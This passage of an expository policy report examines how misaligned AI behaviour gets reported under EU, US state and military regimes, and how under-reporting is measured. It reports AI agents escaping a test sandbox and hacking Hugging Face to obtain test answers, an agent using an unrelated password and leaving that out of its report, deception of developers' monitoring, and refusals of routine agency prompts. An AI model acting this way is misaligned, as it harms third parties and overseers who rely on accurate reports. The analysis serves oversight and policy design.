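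Article 26 of the Act is meant to pass information from people who can see a system to those who can't. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duty. If a deployer has reason to think that normal use may endanger health, it must also warn the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system. This duty applies even if nobody has been harmed, so it could cover the nurse's discovery.

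The hospital in the example, though, built the tool and put it into service, which probably makes it both provider and deployer, so these duties would only require it to inform itself. The company that trained the underlying model is not the provider of the hospital's system, and Article 26 does not require anyone to inform that company.

A wrong dose would probably not have to be reported under Article 73. If the tool is a medical device that needs outside assessment before sale, it counts as high-risk, but Article 73 then requires reports only of fundamental-rights breaches, and device law covers harm to health. If the tool isn't such a device, it is probably not high-risk, because the Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes the triage of emergency patients but not writing medication summaries.

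In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the high-risk regime.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 on paper, but it depends on the postponed rules that define high-risk systems |
| Inform the provider and authorities (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for the listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices |
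| Track and report serious incidents (Article 55) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |

The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems and set out the deployer's duties. Article 73, which contains the duty to report incidents with high-risk systems, is in another chapter, and the amended Article 113, which sets the dates, does not postpone it. In December 2026, that duty therefore seems to be in force even though no system yet legally counts as high-risk.

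Many high-risk systems will remain exempt after the relevant date, because the Act will cover those already on the market only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Further copies of the same design are also exempt, even if the provider sells them later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Hospitals may swap in a newer language model every year, so it will matter a great deal whether that counts as a significant change.

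Some of the authorities that should receive incident reports aren't ready. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office will handle incidents with systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. A hospital that builds on somebody else's model would report to a national authority. But *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), found in July 2026 that only a handful of countries had notified the European Commission of their official contact points. The Commission had issued draft guidance on Article 73 of the Act with a reporting template, but FPF reports that it had not yet published the final version.

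The only AI Act reporting duty with real effect today falls on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category that by default includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, obliges these developers to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The National Law Review confirms that the Omnibus did not delay these rules. A model small enough to run on a hospital's own server may well fall below the 10²⁵ threshold.

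Even above the threshold, the developer can track only the incidents it can find out about. It could set up a reporting address, ask customers to write in and search the news, but Article 55 doesn't require the hospital to answer. The developer's duty also covers only serious incidents as the Act defines them, which excludes near misses.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

American states have taken a different approach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models, which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, an incident must fit one of four categories:

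- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

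The developer has 15 days to report to the California Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's definition. An earlier version would have tied reports to critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, her office announced that developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. Illinois's SB 315 also uses California's definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

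The first three categories all require harm, so the altered dose doesn't qualify. For catastrophic harm, Arnold and Llerena quote a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. They point out that governments would presumably want to hear about a danger before it caused that much harm.

The deception category is the only one that covers misaligned behaviour before it hurts anyone, but it fits poorly with deployments the developer can't observe. The model in the example misled the hospital, but the law concerns deception of the developer. The developer also had no controls or monitoring on the hospital's server for the model to subvert. The category could apply where a developer runs its own classifiers on a customer's network, as OpenAI says it does for the Pentagon, because a model could try to fool those classifiers. Even then, the developer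 must discover the deception before reporting it.

SB 53 might help the nurse, since it tells the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public as well as from developers. But public reports must meet the same definition. The nurse would have to know that a state emergency office collects reports about AI, and then argue that one altered dose demonstrates catastrophic risk.

A case in July 2026 showed that the deception category is uncertain even when the developer can see everything. During an internal test of hacking ability, agents built on two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown security flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-weight models, to get the test answers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible.

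Arnold and Llerena conclude from the definition that California's law arguably did not require OpenAI to report this. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every means available to finish the task, and public information doesn't establish whether they tried to hide what they did. The test aimed to elicit hacking but not an attack on a real company, so the exception for deliberate tests arguably doesn't apply. The hardest condition to meet is that the incident materially increased catastrophic risk, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited. Arnold and Llerena object that a regulator often can't settle such questions without the information a report would provide.

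European law may have been stricter in this case. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. But Hugging Face is a technology company that could detect an intrusion and had good reason to publicise it. A hospital whose nurse has already corrected the summary has much less reason to go public.

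### Near misses, duties and neutral recipients

A reporting system has to accept near misses to pick up the nurse's case. Near misses are usually more common than accidents, and reports of them arrive while there is still time to act. The objection is that no agency could do much with so many reports. Even at 2.9%, the lowest rate of potentially severe errors in the NOHARM tests, a hospital producing 2,000 discharge letters a day would have 58 potential near misses daily, almost all of them ordinary mistakes.

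A narrower trigger would help. For example, a hospital might report only cases in which a model acted against an explicit instruction or left out a step when describing what it did. Arnold and Llerena suggest more broadly that developers should report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, including unexpected behaviour and failures of safeguards. To reduce the burden of reporting, they suggest that companies could send a short notice first and details later, and combine less urgent events into periodic, anonymised reports. Their proposals mainly concern unreleased models inside AI companies, but these methods would work just as well for hospitals.

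Whether to make reporting mandatory is harder to decide. Under a voluntary system, as Arnold and Llerena note, companies that disclose an incident invite more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. But a legal duty needs a definition that a court can enforce, and surprising behaviour is difficult to define in advance. People who fear punishment may also report only the minimum the law requires. One solution is to require reports of a few clearly defined events and provide a protected voluntary channel for everything else.

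Airlines have shared safety reports through a common system for about half a century. In December 1974, before that system existed, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. Similarly, if a hospital fixes a fault in its own copy of a model and tells nobody, other hospitals using that model won't be warned about the fault.

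The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead, with FAA funding. Airlines and pilots must still report accidents to the official investigators.

Anyone involved in aviation, such as a pilot, controller or mechanic, can report a hazard to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove the identifying details and return the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date as proof of filing. NASA alerts the FAA and others who can fix the hazard, and puts the anonymous reports in a public database. In return, the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot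 reported it within ten days and has a clean recent record. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

A neutral recipient of this kind is attractive for AI because hospitals may not want to admit problems to a regulator and may not trust a developer to publicise faults in its own product. But the aviation system encourages pilots to report by waiving penalties, and a nurse who has caught a model's mistake has no penalty to escape. The hospital is more likely to worry about lawsuits and patient privacy, so legal privilege like that protecting reports to patient safety organisations would probably motivate it more than a waived fine.

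Removing identifying details also takes more useful information out of an AI report than out of an aviation report. A pilot's account of a confusing clearance is still useful without the pilot's name, but a report about a language model loses much of its value without the exact prompt, which may be full of patient data. As a compromise, the hospital could keep the prompt and the weights, and report only a description of the incident, the model's version and whether the hospital had retrained it. If several similar reports came in, the recipient could ask the hospitals to run tests on site.

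A regulator can demand documents, inspect a site and order a recall, whereas NASA can only ask and warn. Arnold and Llerena want authorities to have investigative powers, because the most important facts about an incident are often missing from the first report. They also complain that some state laws restrict what agencies may pass on. A neutral recipient's confidentiality rules could cause a similar problem if they were so strict that the developer never learned of the fault.

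*Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief by Lindsey Gailmard, Drew Spence and Daniel Ho, proposes a system that would collect reports of failures, misuse and unexpected behaviour from downstream users as well as developers. The system would cover the nurse's report. Gailmard and colleagues argue that governments could start small and expand the system over time, without a new agency or massive spending.

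The AI Incident Database already does something like this on a voluntary basis. Sidhu and colleagues describe it as a public collection of cases that accepts submissions from anyone and counts near harm as well as harm. A hospital's lawyers would probably hesitate to let staff post there, and neither the hospital nor the developer has any duty to look at it. Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether one model failing in the same way at many separate sites is one incident or many. Any such system would need a rule for this before it could count incidents.

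## Reporting from defence and classified networks

An analyst who sees a model misbehave on a classified network has fewer places to report it than a nurse who sees one misbehave in a hospital. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that companies sell, or governments use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption also covers systems run by private contractors, because it depends on the system's purpose rather than its operator. If a police force later uses a military system for ordinary investigations, the Act applies to that use. California's SB 53 has no general military exemption, but it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A contract that forbids the developer to disclose anything about a classified network would presumably create such a conflict.

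Classification rules would stop most reports even without these exemptions. Under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 US order on classified information, text that restates classified information is itself classified. If an analyst gives a model classified reports to summarise, the prompt is classified, the summary probably is too, and so is a complaint that quotes either. To read the complaint, a person needs a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a "need to know", meaning that someone who holds the information has decided the person needs it for a government task. Fixing a fault in the military's own model might count as such a task, but finding out whether the same fault affects hospitals probably wouldn't.

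Reports can also stall with contractors. Many analysts used Claude inside a larger product such as Maven, which the software company Palantir runs. An analyst who sees something odd will probably call that product's help desk, which may know only that Maven gave a strange answer. Several vendors' models now run on the platform, so someone must first work out which model was responsible. The contractor may also find it quicker to switch models than to report the fault to the developer.

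Some user feedback does get out of these networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster than both, as Vincent reported. But speed is much easier to notice than a concealed step, and users may have little time to look. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds, in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran.

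### How the military reports accidents

The US armed forces have collected accident reports for decades. Department of Defense Instruction 6055.07, *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping*, governs this reporting and sorts mishaps into classes by severity. The dollar thresholds below date from October 2019.

| Class | Injury or illness | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| A | A death or permanent total disability | $2.5 million or more, or the loss of a crewed aircraft |
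| B | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital | $600,000 to $2.5 million |
| C | At least a day away from work | $60,000 to $600,000 |
| D | A lesser injury that needs more than first aid | $25,000 to $60,000 |

After a serious crash, the Air Force runs two separate investigations. A safety board tries to prevent a repeat. It can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use what those witnesses say to discipline anyone. A legal investigation gathers its own evidence for discipline, lawsuits and the public. Keeping the two apart solves much the same problem as sending pilots' reports to NASA, but within one organisation.

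The arrangement can also exclude manufacturers. In 1973 a pilot was badly injured when he ejected from an F-106B fighter. He sued companies responsible for the ejection equipment, and they asked for the confidential statements from the safety investigation. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that the Air Force could withhold them. The services do bring in a manufacturer's engineers, but only when they want technical help. A model developer could expect similar treatment.

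The instruction defines a mishap as an unplanned event that causes injury, illness or damage. The borrowed password caused none of these, so the instruction doesn't require a mishap report. The definition also excludes the direct results of enemy action, so it fits harm in combat poorly. If a model's bad recommendation led to a strike on the wrong building, the case would more likely go to a legal or civilian-harm inquiry than to a safety board.

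The services also take reports of hazards and near misses. Air Force personnel can file hazard reports anonymously, and the Navy circulates them so that other squadrons can learn from them. An analyst could file one about a model, but the safety officers who read them mostly deal with worn parts, unsafe workplaces and confusing procedures, and few would know how to assess a list of database calls.

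The password case fits better under the military's rules for cyber incidents, which cover unauthorised access even if nothing breaks. Investigators would presumably look for an intruder or a careless employee first. If they found neither, they might change the password and close the case. The step the model left out of its report would then be only a detail in a classified file. A model that quietly slanted an intelligence summary would not trigger even this process, because it would have used only the access it was given.

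### Inspectors general, Congress and current policy

An analyst whose supervisor does not act on a concern can go to the Defense Department's inspector general, who runs a hotline and employs people cleared to read classified material. Federal law protects service members who report a breach of the law, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. These categories fit a report that a commander has ignored repeated warnings about a model much better than a report of a single odd log entry, which may not involve any wrongdoing. Inspectors general report to the department and to Congress, so a finding about a model could stay classified and never reach the company that trained it.

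Congressional committees can demand classified briefings, but they have to know what to ask about. The annual defence law for fiscal 2026 created a steering committee on the future of AI and a framework for assessing and overseeing models, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Neither is a general system for collecting incident reports. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley, noted that no federal programme comprehensively monitored AI incidents as of June.

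The administration has prioritised fast adoption. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. In June, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which made assurance, meaning that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars. Kane and Chaudhry, who support faster adoption, object that the memorandum names no office to handle assurance and directs no money to it. According to ML Strategies, the memorandum also has rules on vendor accountability and bars national security agencies from using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance. A ban on certain uses does not help an analyst report what a model did unprompted.

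The defence bill for fiscal 2027 may fill part of the gap. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May, would create a Pentagon programme to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. According to Wiley's briefing, an incident would include any event in which an AI system operates outside approved guardrails or could foreseeably cause unintended harm. The borrowed password incident would probably qualify even though it hurt nobody. Troops, civilian employees and contractors at any level could make protected disclosures, including of classified information, and the programme would share the lessons learned. Contractors would get only a promise that a good-faith report will not *by itself* lead to action against their contract.

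The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would write into law the department's review process for autonomous weapons and AI, including a central repository for incident reports. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's. Provisions often change or disappear when the two chambers negotiate, so the incident programme is far from certain.

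### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

Both of these proposals would collect reports about AI that the military uses. A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would instead make developers report to the military. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would give the defense secretary 180 days to write rules for companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to:

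- report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering them
- report material vulnerabilities and worrying model conduct within 7 days of discovering that they are material
- certify at least every 90 days that the information they have given the Pentagon is still accurate and complete

That information would include who has access to the weights, what security the company has, and whether its models have evaded safeguards or taken autonomous actions unprompted. The bill therefore covers misaligned behaviour before it hurts anyone, unlike most civilian laws. The largest developers would probably meet its threshold, since the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four of them were worth up to $200 million each. The bill would not cover a small contractor that retrains an open-weight model for one command, or the model's original developer if that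 developer has no Pentagon contract.

In June, Gillibrand had introduced a broader bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. It has the same 72-hour and 7-day limits, and its list of reportable conduct includes "deceptive behavior" and "unauthorized autonomous action" that pose a significant risk and that the company has not already disclosed. Before the military could use AI for purposes such as targeting, the department would have to set up logs, continuous monitoring, and procedures for referring anomalous outputs to a person for review. Those requirements would help considerably, because without logs there may be no record of the conduct to report.

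Under both bills, companies send their reports to the Pentagon. That makes sense for faults that a developer finds in its own laboratory. If a model breaks out of a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July, a military command using a related model ought to know. But when a model misbehaves on a classified network, the Pentagon and its contractors already hold the evidence. The developer has seven days to report a problem after discovering it, but it has no way to discover this one. It could certify in good faith every 90 days that its information was complete, even if a log it wasn't allowed to open contained evidence of the misbehaviour.

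Neither bill specifies how this evidence would reach the developer. Under Gillibrand's June bill, a company's report would go to recipients inside the government, including the contracting officer, Cyber Command and the National Security Agency's AI Security Center. If the department discovered an incident itself, it would have to tell the armed services committees within seven days but would not have to tell the company that trained the model.

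Both bills were still proposals in October 2026. The June bill had gone to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Banks has described the insider-threat requirement as part of the annual defence bill, according to Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, and that bill may be its best chance of passing. A much weaker House proposal, Jackson's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered contractors voluntary guidance on insider threats, with no duty to report anything. A compromise between the chambers could be closer to the House version.

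### Why the Pentagon keeps developers out, and why they want reports

Users can easily report a model's problems to its developer when their work isn't secret. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts. Classification did not prevent the agency from telling Anthropic which ones, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or was dissatisfied with the result.

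The developer might also hear about a refusal on a classified network, because a user could complain that the model won't summarise a certain kind of report and would not need to quote one. The developer is less likely to hear about a concealed act, since describing it requires the logs. Government lawyers repeatedly cited the CDC case in their briefs against Anthropic, although everyone had treated the fault as routine. A developer that expects its model's faults to be used against it in court may be less eager to have them on record.

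In court, the government backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with its models during operations. But there are reasons to keep developers out even if they have no back door. Each company that holds a collection of the military's prompts or a list of a model's weaknesses is another target for spies. The prompts would reveal what the military was watching and planning, and the list would help an enemy fool the model.

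Commanders also don't want a supplier to have a say in their missions. Michael complained that Anthropic had wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He was referring to its offer to consider exceptions to its usage limits if the department called in real time. He also faulted the company because one of its executives had questioned the military's use of Claude in an operation when talking to a software vendor. The court could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the legality of the operation or something else. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use.

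This episode matters for safety reporting because a developer that suspects its model has misbehaved has to ask how people were using it. If the Pentagon treats such questions as hostile, other developers have a reason to keep quiet, especially since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told Anthropic that its competitors never raised similar concerns.

Developers have good reasons to ask anyway. The military can stop using a model or restrict its access, but usually only the developer can find the cause in the training and remove it from the next version. In an email to Michael, Amodei justified Anthropic's proposed limits by citing the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". If that knowledge comes only from civilian use, it may be a poor guide to military use. A developer could also check whether a fault found on a classified network affects the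 hospitals and companies that use a related model.

The Pentagon also has a commercial reason to withhold records of real military work, because they would make valuable training data. The Senate committee's defence bill would bar contractors from training commercial products on department information, according to Traders Union's *Senate NDAA markup adds Warren-backed housing and contractor transparency measures*. If interpreted strictly, the provision could also stop a developer from using examples of a classified failure to correct the model it sells to other customers.

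### Getting a report back to the developer

One limited channel already exists. When the department tested a new Claude model before deployment, Anthropic responded to its feedback and requests. A contract clause might be enough to extend this channel to faults that users find later, and the department would still control what it passed on.

Letting the developer's own cleared employees read the logs, as OpenAI's arrangement may allow, would provide the richest information. They could see the exact prompt, question the analyst and run the model again on the spot. But they couldn't describe the secret parts to colleagues without clearances, who may include the people who trained the model. They could try to write an unclassified imitation of the case that produces the same behaviour. If it worked, the whole company could study it, but if it didn't, nobody could be sure whether the fault was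 absent or the imitation had left out whatever triggered it. Clearances are also slow to get. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months of vetting. Finally, employees who judge their own company's product have a conflict of interest.

A sanitised summary would reach more people. An official would remove the secrets and send the developer an unclassified account, much as intelligence agencies write versions of their reports for readers with lower clearances. For the password case, the official might write that an agent working in one database used a password from an unrelated file to open another, left this out of its report, and did the same in three of twenty replays. The official would also include the model version and the tools the agent had. With that information, the developer could start looking for similar behaviour in its own tests.

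A summary leaves out the original wording. A model's behaviour can depend on small details of a prompt, and the official who removes them may not know which ones matter. Summaries also take time to clear for release, and a large collection of them can be secret even when each one is harmless, for instance if together they reveal which command uses which model and how much. Summaries are therefore better suited to reporting single serious cases than to counting common ones.

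The third possibility is for a government evaluator with clearances, such as the AI Security Center, to investigate on the classified network and report its conclusions to the developer. The evaluator could read the full logs without giving a private company access to them, and it could compare models from different developers, which wouldn't share such data with each other. But it would lack much of the developer's knowledge of how the model was made. One team failed to find a model's hidden objective without its training data, and an evaluator with every classified log could similarly miss the cause of a model's behaviour. The developer also couldn't check the evaluator's conclusions.

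An evaluator also needs enough staff. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI vendors authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon did not expand its evaluation workforce or infrastructure to match.

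## How much goes unreported, and how that is measured

A hospital or a military command can have a form, a hotline and a legal duty to report, and still report almost nothing. The number of reports doesn't show how many cases went unreported, because ten reports could come from ten cases or from a thousand. To find out, researchers have to count the cases another way and check how many reached the reporting system. The under-reporting rate is the share that didn't. No published study seems to have measured this rate for misaligned AI behaviour, but researchers have measured it for drugs, vaccines and hospital care for decades.

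### Comparing reports with a fuller count

The simplest way to measure under-reporting is to search a small area thoroughly. Researchers might read every chart on a few wards for six months and check whether each drug reaction they find is in the national reporting system. If they find 200 reactions and the system holds 12 of them, the under-reporting rate is 94%.

For a rare disease, researchers can start from a registry, which lists everyone with the diagnosis. They can also follow a cohort, such as a group of patients who all take the same drug, and ask each of them about side effects. If they can't match individual patients, they can compare rates. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), who work for a drug company, did this for two kinds of eye drops in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*. They compared reactions reported per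 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions found per 10,000 daily doses in a study that actively followed patients. Comparing rates requires knowing the amount of use, or exposure, which a hospital could measure by counting its model's outputs but the developer usually can't.

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) covers 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions reported with those found by a more intensive search. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the results ran from 82% to 98%. Rates were similar in general practices and hospitals.

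These under-reporting rates count both cases that nobody noticed and cases that were noticed but not reported, because a thorough search also finds reactions that no doctor recognised at the time. In the invented example of the discharge letters, staff caught one case in five and reported one in ten of those, so only 2% of cases led to a report. The under-reporting rate was therefore 98%, which is no worse than many rates measured for drugs.

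Alatawi and Hansen used a cruder method for reports to the FDA in *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2017). They divided the number of reports by an estimate of how much people used each drug, then compared the result with the side effect rate predicted by drug labels and published papers. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the FDA had received between 0.01% and 44% of the expected reports, depending on the side effect. For some other drugs the figure was over 100%. A true reporting rate can't exceed 100%, so either some estimates were wrong, or some reports were duplicates or named the wrong drug.

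Even a careful search finds only events that left a trace. A reviewer with patients' charts could find a wrong dose in an AI-drafted letter, but not a password that an agent used and never mentioned. Concealed acts would be missing from both the reports and the search's count, so the measured under-reporting rate would be lower than the real one.

### Estimating the total from two incomplete lists

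Sometimes nobody has a full count, only two partial lists. Ecologists have the same problem with fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later catch a second batch. The share of the second batch that carries marks tells them roughly what share of all the fish they caught the first time. This is capture–recapture. If the first list has *n*₁ cases, the second has *n*₂, and *m* cases are on both, the estimated total is

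*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose a hospital's staff report 40 letters with a missing drug warning in a year. A pharmacist who hasn't seen those reports checks charts and finds 50 such letters, of which the staff had reported 10, or 20%. If the staff reported 20% of all such letters, the total is 40 / 0.20 = 200. The two lists together contain 80 different letters, so about 120 are on neither. With only ten matches, the uncertainty from chance alone means the true total could be anywhere from roughly 110 to 270.

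The formula assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that a case on the first list is as likely as any other case to be on the second. That assumption usually fails, because a case that is easy for one person to spot is easy for others too. In the made-up figures below, a monitor and the staff work separately, but some cases are much easier to spot than others.

| | True number | Staff report | Monitor finds | On both lists | Estimate |
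|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to spot | 100 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 100 |
| Hard to spot | 400 | 20 | 40 | 2 | 400 |
| All cases together | 500 | 80 | 90 | 32 | 225 |

The formula gives the right number for each row of similar cases, but less than half the true number when the rows are combined. Splitting the cases by difficulty would fix this, but only if the hospital knew which cases were hard to spot and had found enough of them. If the model hid some acts so well that neither list contained any of them, no calculation from the two lists could show how many there were.

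Real data show the same error. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looked up 903 AI-enabled devices in MAUDE, the FDA's device-report database, and in the safety notices that regulators publish in 18 European countries. It also recorded which devices had been recalled, so its figures can be used to test the formula. Of the recalled devices, 14 appeared in MAUDE, 15 in the European notices and 8 in both. The formula therefore predicts about 26 recalled devices, but there were 43. Since the two lists together contain 21 different recalled devices, the formula implies that about five were missing from them, when 22 were. Widely sold devices, and those with diligent manufacturers, are probably more likely to appear on both lists.

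The estimate can also be too high. If the pharmacist skips charts that staff have already reported, the overlap shrinks and the estimated total grows. The same happens if nobody can tell that two entries describe the same case. This is a real risk for AI reports, because a hospital or an intelligence agency would remove the names, times and wording needed to match them.

### Harm that hospital systems miss

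Reading whole charts is slow, so reviewers often use a trigger tool, a checklist of clues that something may have gone wrong, such as an order for an antidote or an unplanned return to surgery. When reviewers find a clue, they read further and decide whether the patient's care caused harm. In *"Global Trigger Tool" Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*, Classen and colleagues (2011) compared methods of detecting harm on 795 patients' charts from three American hospitals. The trigger tool found 354 harmful events, a method based on billing codes found 35, and staff had voluntarily reported 4.

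A hospital could write similar triggers for AI. A program could compare each AI-drafted letter with the version the doctor signed and flag those where somebody changed a dose or added a warning. This would find many of the corrections that staff make without reporting them. It would miss faults that nobody corrected, so the hospital would also need a separate check on the signed letters.

The best recent figures on American hospitals come from the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). Its reviewers found that a quarter of a sample of Medicare patients, most of them over 65, were harmed during hospital stays in October 2018. HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded those events, and published the results in July 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*.

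Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that, of 266 harm events at 154 hospitals, 49% were absent from the hospitals' systems and the records on another 16% were unclear. The hospitals had definitely captured the other 94, or 35%. They found most of these by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time, so hospitals that relied on staff reports alone would have captured far fewer. There was enough information on 48 of the captured events to tell what happened next, and the hospitals had investigated 17 of those.

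Hospitals reported even fewer events to outside bodies. HHS OIG's companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, and that they reported 5 of those 15. They voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79. Outside bodies therefore received reports of 12 of the 266 events, or less than 5%. This is close to Hazell and Shakir's median of 6% for drug reactions that reach a reporting system, although no rule required hospitals to report most of these events.

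The same office's 2012 study found that hospitals missed 86% of harm events, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Part of the apparent improvement may be because the 2012 study looked at incident reports, while the 2025 study also gave hospitals credit for other kinds of surveillance.

Of the missed events, staff missed 46% because they didn't think of them as harm. In another 20%, they found the harm hard to distinguish from the patient's disease. A missing warning in an AI-drafted letter could go unnoticed in the same way, because if the patient later bled, the illness would be an obvious explanation.

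### Why reporting rates vary so much

Reporting rates differ widely between kinds of event. *The Reporting Sensitivities of Two Passive Surveillance Systems for Vaccine Adverse Events* (Rosenthal and Chen, 1995) estimated that the US vaccine reporting system received reports of about 70% of polio cases caused by the oral vaccine but fewer than 1% of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System* (Miller and colleagues, 2020) later studied anaphylaxis, a sudden and dangerous allergic reaction, and Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The table adds Australian and Canadian figures on severe drug reactions from a review, *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

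| Event | Share reported |
|---|---|
| Polio from the oral vaccine, US | About 70% |
| Anaphylaxis after vaccination, US | 13% to 76%, depending on the vaccine |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome after vaccination, US | 12% to 64%, depending on the vaccine |
| Rash after measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, US | Under 1% |
| Severe skin reactions to drugs, one Australian centre | 71.6% of 81 patients |
| Anaphylaxis from drugs other than antimicrobials, Australia | 47.5% of 80 patients |
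| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, Canada | 4% of 674 cases |

People generally report serious, well-known drug reactions much more often than mild or unfamiliar ones. Hazell and Shakir found a median under-reporting rate of 85% in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, compared with 94% overall. In five studies of general practices, the rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones.

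Even severe harms often go unreported. Canada's national programme received reports of only one in 25 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, an often fatal condition in which the skin comes away in sheets. In five hospital studies, the under-reporting rate for more serious reactions was 95%. HHS OIG found that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary harm. In a separate study from September 2025, listed on HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page, nursing homes had failed to report 43% of the falls that seriously injured a resident and led to a hospital stay.

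Whether doctors report a reaction may depend more on how familiar they are with its link to the drug than on how severe it is. A doctor who sees polio in a recently vaccinated child already knows that the oral vaccine can cause it, and health officials will probably investigate the case anyway. A doctor who sees skin peeling off a patient on five drugs has an emergency to treat and may not know which drug caused it. If this is right, the AI faults that are easiest to notice, such as the deleted folder, are also the most likely to be reported once noticed, while a subtle bias towards one manufacturer's drugs could go unreported even if it harmed many patients.

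### Late and incomplete device reports

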